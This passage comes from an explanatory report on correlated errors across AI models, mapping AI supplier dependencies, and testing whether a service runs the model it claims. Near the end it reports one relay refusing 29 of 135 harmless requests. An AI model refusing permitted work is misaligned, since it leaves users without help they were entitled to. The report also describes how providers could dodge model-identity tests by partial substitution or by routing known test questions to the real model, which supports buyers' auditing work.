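A shared tester also sees more cases of a rare problem. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, a developer running 5,000 simulations would probably see none, while a tester running 50,000 across several customers could expect up to five. In this case, Irregular had the wider view but did not notice the problem before Anthropic did.

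SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether their tests used a faulty configuration. This would require the tester to keep the settings for every run, which would make the next mistake easier to deal with.

Developers are also adding assessors, though some assessors work with more than one developer. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, a non-profit research group, was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, and Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Developers could have two testers each build their own tests and also run a small common set, which would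 keep results comparable without relying on one firm. If the testers got different results for the same model on the common set, there would be a fault in at least one tester's work.

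## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

The insurer's clerk looks for disagreements between the two assistants, and so will miss a mistake that both make. Researchers have repeatedly found that models from different companies fail on the same questions, and even give the same wrong answers, more often than chance would predict. Running the assistants on different companies' models may therefore prevent fewer shared mistakes than expected. The cause of the overlap is harder to establish, and it affects whether choosing a different second model would help.

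### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem decades before AI vendors existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system follows the majority when the programs' outputs differ. This works only if most teams avoid any given mistake.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether the failures of 27 independently written programs were unrelated. The programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated, as Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on the use of AI to write, defend and attack software. The programmers had not copied from each other, but people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

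Two other researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, explained mathematically how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Suppose half of the insurer's claims are easy and half are hard, and two models each misread 1% of the easy claims and 19% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Suppose also that within each group, a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Both models would misread about 1.8% of all claims, nearly all of them hard, compared with 1% if their mistakes were unrelated across all claims. An excess of joint failures therefore doesn't by itself show that two models share a component.

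Ghanem cites work by Littlewood and Miller showing that teams forced to use different methods could, in principle, fail together less often than they would by chance, because each method would be strong where the other was weak.

Using separate organisations does not guarantee independent checks. Under IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, a checker counts as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same AI model.

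### How often wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most right answers whether or not they have anything in common.

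On HELM, each question has three wrong options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair there agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

Individual pairs vary widely around the average. Two closely related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and one pair from different companies did so even more often.

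Holding the other measured factors equal, Kim and colleagues estimated that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing an architecture, which they could check only for the open models on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points.

More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy, roughly six times the effect of sharing a company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added only about 5 points, slightly less than sharing a company did.

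An insurer that buys the two most accurate models may therefore find that their remaining mistakes are more alike, but it could still end up with fewer shared mistakes. If two weak models both misread 300 claims and give the same wrong answer on half of them, the clerk misses 150 errors. If two strong models both misread 60 and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters, the clerk misses 45.

Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model marks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the marking key, other models got credit for making the same mistakes. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. An insurer that asks one assistant to grade the other would probably get too favourable a result for the weaker one.

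### A simulated job market

For a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves as the standard. Two models of average accuracy from different companies differed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. Coming from the same company had no statistically clear effect on this similarity. People can reasonably disagree about a résumé, so some of these differences may not have been mistakes.

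The researchers used the ratings to simulate employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different models picked at random, around 20% got none. If every employer used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interview. Using models from one company, or the latest model from each, left somewhat more applicants without an interview than picking models at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of using a single model.

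Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Employers also change their offers when a candidate goes elsewhere, so the researchers ran a second simulation in which each employer could hire one person and applicants chose among their offers. Employers did worst when they all used one model. They did best with each company's latest model. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but for employers their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

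However, the successful applicants got jobs they liked more when every employer used the same model, because the people it rated highly had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when employers decided at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

### Voting among programs

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues asked Knight and Leveson's question about code written by AI in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, using three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on ordinary and extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed.

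If two programs each fail two of ten tests at random, they will share 0.4 failures on average. Using this kind of baseline, Nogueira and colleagues found significantly more shared failures than expected by chance in about 66% of program pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on extreme ones. Changing the model made the most difference, changing the programming language made some, and changing the instructions made almost none.

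They then let groups of programs vote. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what the groups would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. The best-matched pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69% with five programs.

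No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while groups that combined it with GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.97. Shared failures limited the benefit of combining models, and weaker models may also have outvoted better ones. This result is a stronger argument against voting than against the insurer's arrangement, because the clerk does not follow a majority. A second model that is worse overall can still be useful to the clerk if it disagrees when the first is wrong.

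The researchers read roughly 650 of the failed programs to find out why they failed. One problem depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and 34 faulty programs failed its tests in 16 different patterns. Most of them made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the arrangement. Test results alone would have made these programs look more varied than they were.

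Nogueira and colleagues also found that the stronger models' failures were less like other models' failures, which seems to contradict the leaderboard result. But they measured whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether models that were both wrong chose the same answer. Strong models could share fewer failures and still be more likely to give the same wrong answer when both fail. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the difference may not have a single cause.

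### Does a different company help?

Leaderboards compare models that differ in many ways at once. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, August 2026) reports an experiment that deliberately varied the model. Two AI agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and ordinary code scored their work. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model, with 6,000 tasks for each of the three.

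| Second agent's model | Both failed | Expected if unrelated | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, the same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral 8B, also from Mistral | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, from Google | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

Ministral 8B was a weaker model than Gemma. It failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for Gemma, and those extra failures lowered its share of joint failures. This is why the last column seems to show that changing the company made matters worse.

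Odds ratios avoid this problem because they do not depend on how often each agent fails overall. When both agents used the same model, the second agent's odds of failing were about 784 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. The ratio was about 131 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma. Changing the model clearly lowered the ratio, but the difference between the two companies was small enough to be chance.

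An agent that receives bad work from another is more likely to fail, which could explain some of the joint failures. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same benefit from changing the model when the agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. They also found that replacing a third agent did not change the results of a pair that kept the same model throughout.

This is good evidence that replacing a second copy of a model with a different model reduces joint failures. It is much weaker evidence that the company does not matter, because the researchers tried only one substitute from each company. Another Google model might have had less in common with Mistral's. All three models were small, so the size of the effect may differ for GPT or Claude.

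### Predicting joint failure from ordinary answers

If a company's name is a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes, a buyer might learn more from the text the models write. Tieman and Markou tested this in September 2026 in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model, and used a file compressor to compare the models. A compressor shortens text by finding patterns, so if one model's answer helps it shorten another's, the two answers have patterns in common.

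Two texts can also compress well together just because they use letters and symbols at the same rates. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the measurement after shuffling the contents of each answer, and removed the part of the difference that the shuffled text accounted for. The remainder measures how differently two models order their text. They call this inferred generative-process diversity, although it does not reveal the calculations inside a model.

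Pairs that differed more on this measure gave fewer matching wrong answers across ten sets of test questions. The average rank correlation was -0.216 (95% interval -0.309 to -0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten sets, but on six of them the interval included zero. The excess of matching errors was 48% lower in the most different group of pairs than in the most similar group.

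A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. The result also depends on the correction for shuffled text. Without it, pairs that differed more shared slightly more errors. The insurer could use the measure to choose which models to test together, but not as a substitute for testing. Tieman and Markou have not yet shown that choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

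### Are the shared mistakes real?

Two models can appear to make the same mistake when both give a correct answer that a faulty answer key marks wrong. This could distort comparisons of accurate models most. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, those keys account for at most 4% of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 500 questions, but up to 20% for a model marked wrong on 100. Some of the extra agreement between accurate models on the leaderboards may therefore be agreement on right answers.

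*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows how much marking can matter. Sánchez put the same 41 questions about a large folder of invented finance and insurance documents to a leading model from each of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the original marking, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.43. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, 47% were missed by four or more of the six.

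The marking program had rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". After provisional rescoring, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share of questions that most models missed fell to 14%. Sánchez warns that neither pair of figures is a reliable estimate, partly because the rescoring accepted some answers that human review did not support. With only 41 questions, even perfect marking would leave considerable uncertainty. But the errors were positively correlated under both methods, so faulty marking explained some of the overlap but probably not all.

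### Hard questions and tempting answers

Sánchez's questions also varied greatly in difficulty. When the models had to search the whole folder, each answered at least 91% of the two-step questions correctly under the original marking, but only 38–71% of the five-step questions. This variation alone would make the models' failures overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee explained.

Kuai and colleagues designed their test of 18 models to remove this effect. For each pair, they used the failure rate of the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was. They then calculated how often both models in the pair should fail at that level of difficulty and counted only joint failures beyond that rate. They gave more weight to easy questions, because two models that both miss a question nearly every other model gets right are more likely to share a weakness.

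A question can also have one wrong answer that attracts almost everyone. If a claim form gives a date as 03/04, two unrelated models might both read it as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April. Kuai and colleagues allowed for this by checking how often the other failing models chose each wrong option. Pairs with more unexplained overlap also tended to approve each other's wrong answers more often, with correlations of about 0.5. When the researchers gave less weight to checkers that resembled the model under review, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote.

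The other studies control for less. The table shows how far each design can rule out these explanations.

| Study | Faulty answer key | Questions hard for everyone | Tempting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | Partly, by counting only questions both models got wrong | No |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Largely, by using solutions written by people | Partly, by separating ordinary and extreme inputs | No |
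| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Largely, by scoring with fixed code | Only for the effect of changing the model | No |
| Tieman and Markou | No | Partly | Yes |
| Kuai and colleagues | No | Yes, as judged by other models | Yes, as judged by other models |
| Sánchez | Partly, by provisional rescoring | No | No |

None of these designs can identify common training data as the cause. If most models had learned the same false claim from the web, Kuai and colleagues would count the question as a hard one with a tempting wrong answer, and so subtract the effect of the shared data. Their method can show that two models have more in common than models generally do, but not how much all models have in common.

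Even without repeating Bommasani and colleagues' training experiment with large models, researchers could learn more by asking people the questions they give the models. If people who know the subject find a question easy but most models give the same wrong answer, difficulty probably doesn't explain the error, and a common source becomes more plausible.

The insurer can estimate how many errors its two assistants share without knowing the cause. Staff can check a random sample of the claims on which the summaries agree, since the clerk already checks the disagreements.

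## How can documents reveal what lies beneath a supplier?

Checking a sample of the claims on which both assistants agree would show the insurer how many mistakes they share, but not what the assistants have in common or whether one outage or break-in could affect both. For that, the insurer needs a map of what each product depends on. Much of the information is already public, in documents that companies wrote for investors, lawyers and engineers.

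### Building the map

The insurer's staff should first list the tasks that must continue if an AI product fails, such as summarising claims, and then list every product that could do each task. They can map products that nobody would need in an emergency later, to keep the map small.

For each product, staff should record the gateway, the model and its version, the base model, the host and region, the inference software, the safety classifier and the data suppliers. They should do the same for any model the product falls back on.

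Staff then mark each entry as confirmed, inferred or unknown. An entry is confirmed if a dated document from the supplier names the component for that product, and inferred if the evidence is indirect, such as a news report that the supplier rents from Oracle. If there is neither kind of evidence, staff write "unknown" rather than leave a gap, because a later reader could take a gap to mean that the product has no such dependency. Each entry also needs a source and a date.

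Finally, staff look for companies that recur, sometimes under different names. Cen and colleagues, who mapped the AI industry from public documents, had to merge DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini into Google. It is also worth asking whether two unknown entries are the same company.

### The map as a graph

A map with more than a few suppliers is easier to read as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A supplies something B uses. The points in Cen and colleagues' graph are organisations, while Hopkins and colleagues use models and datasets. The insurer needs both kinds of graph, because a graph of organisations would show that one company's bankruptcy could affect both assistants, and a graph of components would show that both came from one base model, even if two unrelated companies had fine-tuned it.

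Hopkins and colleagues call A an ancestor of B if a path of arrows leads from A to B. A shared dependency is a common ancestor. To find one, staff start at each assistant, follow the arrows backwards and note every point they reach. If one assistant runs on Claude and the other on GPT, both paths lead back to Amazon, because Anthropic and OpenAI both rent from it.

Staff can follow only the arrows that someone knows about. Hopkins and colleagues define hidden interactions as those between ancestors more than *m* steps back, where *m* is the number of steps back that a component's owner can see. If each vendor knows only its own provider (*m* = 1), neither can see the link to Amazon. The insurer then has to ask the providers as well as the vendors, or find the link in public documents.

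An arrow shows that a dependency exists but not how much it matters. Staff can note on each arrow whether the product stops without that supplier and which kinds of failure could pass along it. For example, they would label the arrow for a hosting provider with "loss of service" and "compromise", and the arrow for a training data supplier with "shared error" and "compromise".

### What each document can show

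| Document | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The model or region the supplier must use; notice of changes | The supplier's own suppliers, unless the buyer asked for them |
| List of data subprocessors | Companies that may handle customers' personal data, with their purpose and location | Chipmakers, training-data firms and others that never handle that data |
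| Model or system card | The model's version and test results; sometimes its base model | Hosts and exact data sources |
| Status page | Which products failed, and when | The cause, or the name of the supplier at fault |
| Incident report | Components that no other document mentions | Anything that has not yet failed |
| Company filing | Large contracts, notice periods and major risks | Small contracts; which facility serves which product |
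| Bill of materials | The software, models and datasets inside a product | Whatever lies behind another company's API |

Incident reports are often the most specific documents about a supplier's dependencies. Anthropic's account of its 2025 bugs revealed that the company depended on a shortcut in Google's compiler, which no buyer would have found in a contract. But companies choose what to name, and OpenAI's account of its November 2025 browser errors did not identify the network provider at fault. Model documentation can also come late, as when Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi, the model it was built on.

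A data subprocessor is a company that handles personal data on a supplier's behalf. Suppliers publish lists of their subprocessors for privacy reasons, but the lists are also useful for finding shared hosts. They occasionally include data firms too, such as Innodata, which Google Cloud names as a data-labelling subprocessor for its AI services. This is only a hint about training data, because Innodata may label customers' own data rather than examples for Google's models.

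### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the two most widely used formats: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP. If both of the insurer's vendors supplied a software bill of materials, a simple program could compare the two lists and find every package the vendors shared.

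Ordinary inventories leave out much of what determines a model's answers. According to *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), an AI system's behaviour also depends on where its data came from, its settings, the environment it runs in and when it runs. SPDX and CycloneDX now have extensions for recording models and datasets.

*TAIBOM* (2025) describes tools that automatically search source code or finished programs for components, including some that developers never declared. No similar search of a finished model can list the web pages it was trained on, so the developer has to record them during training.

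*AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that takes facts from the systems developers use to train and run models, then uses a language model to write the rest of the SPDX document. The tool's developers had not yet tested how well it works when records are incomplete. Until they do, a buyer should treat any entry the language model wrote as inferred.

A bill of materials also covers only what its author knows. A vendor that calls Claude can name the model but cannot list Anthropic's hosts or training data unless Anthropic discloses them.

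### What Anthropic's documents show

Suppose one of the insurer's assistants calls Claude through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic's subprocessor list is a good place to start. A copy that ConductAtlas (2026) made on 21 July names 20 companies. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure provide cloud infrastructure for all of Anthropic's products, and Cloudflare routes their traffic. Other companies matter only for certain features, such as WorkOS for single sign-on in business products and Brave Search for web searches. An assistant that never searches the web may not need Brave.

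The list gives "Worldwide" as the location of all three clouds. Anthropic says elsewhere that it stores data in the United States and by default may send requests to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia, though some customers can choose where their requests go. The insurer can therefore confirm the hosts and the possible regions, but not which building handles a particular claim.

SpaceX was missing from the July list, although it had disclosed two months earlier that Anthropic was renting its computers. The filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, covers both Colossus and Colossus II, so Anthropic was using more of SpaceX's centres than Colossus 1 alone. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time, so one fault in Memphis could have affected both Claude and Grok.

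Anthropic filed its own prospectus for a share sale on 26 October. In it, the company put its spending under the SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Press coverage quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* also reports up to $86 billion for chips rented from Nscale and Lambda, two smaller hosts that were not on the July list.

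According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List*, the list covers only companies that help process personal data for customers. Anthropic might have omitted the missing hosts because it was using them only for training, or because their capacity was not ready. It might also not count a company that rents out machines without access to the data on them. So although SpaceX is a confirmed supplier to Anthropic, it is unknown whether it hosts the insurer's assistant.

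The prospectus also identifies dependencies deeper in the supply chain. Anthropic names TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports Anthropic's warning that if a large facility failed, its other infrastructure might not be able to cover the loss. Nearly a third of the 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Since companies going public commonly list many risks, these warnings show little about how likely a dependency is to fail, though they are good evidence that it exists.

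The way a vendor buys Claude also affects which companies it depends on. Customers who bought through Amazon and Google accounted for 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If the insurer's vendor had bought Claude through Amazon, the list of possible hosts would probably be much shorter, but the vendor would also depend on its Amazon account.

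The insurer can now compare this assistant with one that runs on GPT.

| Entry | Assistant on Claude | Assistant on GPT | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Amazon, Google, Microsoft (confirmed); SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda (unknown for this product) | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave (inferred from announcements) | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Network edge | Cloudflare (confirmed) | Cloudflare for ChatGPT's website (inferred); unknown for the API | Cloudflare |
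| Chip manufacturer | TSMC (confirmed) | TSMC (inferred) | TSMC |
| Inference software | Google's compiler on some servers in 2025 (confirmed); the rest unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Data suppliers | Mercor (inferred from press reports) | Mercor (confirmed) | Mercor, though perhaps not the same data |

None of these overlaps shows that one failure would stop both assistants, but the insurer now knows which companies to ask about.

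### A public map of the industry

Cen and colleagues' dataset (November 2026) can save a buyer some of this searching. For each of 36 developers of large models, a program searched Google month by month for pages about partnerships, investments and other deals. A language model then read every page twice and recorded the two parties to each relationship it found, the kind of relationship, its direction, and whether it was established or only proposed. The dataset draws on over 13,000 documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and includes about 9,700 organisations. For their analyses, Cen and colleagues dropped organisations with fewer than three records, which left 4,520.

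Google has the most connections (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But this count includes both suppliers and customers. The researchers therefore also used SpringRank, which scores organisations higher the further upstream they are. TSMC has the highest SpringRank score among suppliers of goods and services, although it is not among the 15 organisations with the most connections. SpringRank is more useful to a buyer looking for hidden dependencies, because a company far upstream may never deal directly with the buyer's vendors.

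To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues calculated each company's share of all recorded relationships, squared the shares and added them up:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. If 100 companies each had 1% of the relationships, H would be 0.01 and the result would be 100. The result was about 18 for chips and computing, although that part of the network included 740 companies. It was about 28 for models, which included 1,204 companies, and about 38 for data, which included 559.

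These figures count relationships in documents, so a billion-dollar lease can count the same as a small partnership. Cen and colleagues think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. Starting the search with large model developers has the opposite effect, making those companies look more central than a broader search might.

Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by grouping organisations that share many connections, then counting each organisation's connections outside its group. Google had 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. In chips and computing, Nvidia had 165 and AMD, in second place, had 48. They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of organisations with many outside connections. The count is only a rough guide to what would happen if one failed, because it includes investments and partnerships that could end without stopping any product.

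The language model seems to have extracted relationships accurately. The researchers compared 50 random records with their sources and found 45 correct in every field they checked. One had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four, mostly because pages were unavailable. One error in 46 is about 2%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 11%. The researchers did not check the direction of each relationship, which matters most for deciding who depends on whom. They also could not use this check to find relationships the model had missed.

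A correctly extracted record can still be misleading. One record describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while a document from April 2026 describes the partnership as no longer exclusive. In any month, about 80% of the relationships have only one source document. Even widely covered deals can be uncertain. In February 2026, some reports put Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion.

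The dataset leaves out private deals, and the searches were in English. It covers large model developers best, so a buyer will learn more about OpenAI's hosts than about a small vendor's gateway. The records also connect organisations rather than products, so if the insurer finds that Amazon supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, it should enter Amazon as inferred for each assistant and then ask the vendors to confirm.

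### How often to renew the map

A map of a supplier's dependencies can go out of date within weeks. StackPosture (2026) counted 18 companies on Anthropic's subprocessor list on 10 June, and there were 20 by 9 July. Microsoft Azure seems to have been added only in March, according to *Anthropic Subprocessor Changes* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

Contract terms also change. Under the terms SpaceX had disclosed by June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, and either company could have ended the arrangement by early November. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that by October the price was about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and neither company could leave before April 2027. Some hosts on a map may not be providing anything yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments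 depend on conditions such as another company's financing or permits, or can be ended early.

Three months is a reasonable interval for a buyer to update its map, because major hosting contracts can end on 90 days' notice, though no study establishes how often a buyer should do so. If a map has 40 entries and each has a 3% chance of changing in any month, three or four entries would be out of date after three months and about 12 after a year.

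A new model version, a change of owner, an outage or a notice of new subprocessors should prompt an immediate check. Anthropic lets customers subscribe to subprocessor notices. Staff should also keep old versions of the map. If a supplier reports in December that someone broke into its systems in July, the insurer needs to know who was using that supplier in July.

### Questions to put to a supplier

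Documents will leave some entries unknown. A short set of questions can fill many of them:

- Which provider, model and version answer our requests, and what does the product switch to if they fail?
- Did you or your provider build the model from another company's base model?
- Do requests pass through a gateway, and can you bypass it?
- Which companies and regions host the product? Do any leased facilities serve it, or are they only for training?
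- If a leased facility fails, will your incident report name it?
- Whose inference software and safety classifier do you use, and does the product stop if the classifier is unavailable?
- Which outside firms supplied data or ratings for the model?
- How much notice will you give before changing any of this?

The insurer should ask the vendor for dated, written answers, including whether the product could run without each named supplier. A vendor that does not know can ask its provider. If neither will answer, the insurer should leave the entry marked as unknown. The insurer can put the most important answers into the contract so that the vendor has to report changes. It can also check some answers with technical tests.

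### Why suppliers keep some of this secret

Suppliers have security reasons for withholding details. An attacker who knows the exact version of a vendor's inference software can look for its known flaws, and a list of buildings could help someone plan a physical attack. But security is a weaker reason for withholding the names of cloud companies, since Anthropic already publishes the names of those it uses.

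Suppliers also have commercial reasons to keep contract terms private. A rival could use the terms in its own negotiations, and hosts may require confidentiality. Anthropic removed the total of its computing commitments from the public version of its prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). In May, the US financial regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX based its case for not filing them on the 90-day exit.

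The insurer has little use for most of these details. It needs to know whether both assistants depend on the same facility, so a supplier could name its hosts and regions under a confidentiality agreement and leave out prices, addresses and software versions. The insurer would still need to hear quickly if a flaw in that software affected its product.

If two rival vendors refuse to reveal their suppliers to a customer, both could give their lists to an outside auditor, who would tell an insurer only which names appear on both. The auditor would need to use consistent names for suppliers. It would also need to ask about regions, or it might report an overlap at Amazon when the vendors use Amazon's services on different continents. It should delete each list after comparing it, so that a later break-in can't expose it.

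## Can tests reveal which model a product runs?

A vendor's written answer about its model may be wrong or out of date, so the insurer may want to test the product. The insurer might ask whether a service runs the model it claims to run, whether two products run the same model, or whether one model descends from another. A tester who can only send prompts can investigate the first question fairly well and the second less well. Answering the third requires the weights of both models.

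### Comparing many answers

Because a model's answers to one prompt vary by chance, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers:

1. Send about 25 prompts to the service, ten times each.
2. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted copy of the claimed model.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
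4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the service differs from the trusted copy.

The distance is

D = S(service, service) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(service, copy)

where S is the average number of matching positions. If both sets come from one model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, but answers from different sources match in only nine, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

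In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for watermarked or quantized models. Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The test detected a swap to a different model every time, except between some Llama models, where it detected the swap about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that sold Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove that a company used the wrong model, since quantization or different settings could also cause it, but some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the services from Together AI, Microsoft and Deepinfra passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author,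 co-founded Together AI.

### How a provider could pass

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods against a provider that tries to hide a substitution. In earlier work, programs trained to recognise a model's writing had told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used similar programs to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

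Asking a model its name is also unreliable. A hidden instruction such as "You are Llama" often changed the answer, and models correctly reported details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

A provider can also use a substitute model for only some answers. When a quantized model produced 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service about as often as it would flag one that made no substitutions. For smaller models, the test usually failed to detect the quantized version even when it produced every answer. A provider that recognises well-known test questions could send only those to the real model.

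Honest providers can fail these tests too. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own copy of the same model to always choose the most likely token. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because the chips and inference software differed.

The probabilities a model assigns to each token are much better evidence of which model is running than its text is. But the tester needs a trusted copy of the model, and the provider has to reveal the probabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI revealed them for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic revealed none.

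### Accuracy tests on 20 relays

Buyers cannot download GPT or Claude, but they can use the developer's own API as the trusted copy. Wu and colleagues did this in October 2026 in their study of 20 relays. For both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they chose 25 questions that the model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's.

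They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that cheap relays are worse. The flagged problems also varied widely. One relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API, while another was flagged for a gap of under six percentage points.

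The researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later. Nine were flagged both times, five lost their flag and two gained one. Without a similar retest of the official API against itself, it is unclear how many flags would have changed by chance.

Two of the newly flagged results had different likely causes. One relay sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, which suggests that some requests were reaching an older model. Another relay refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official API refused one. Added instructions or a safety classifier could explain the refusals without any change of model.

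Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models to see what their test could miss. The table shows how often the test flagged the mixture.

| Claimed model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |
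| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
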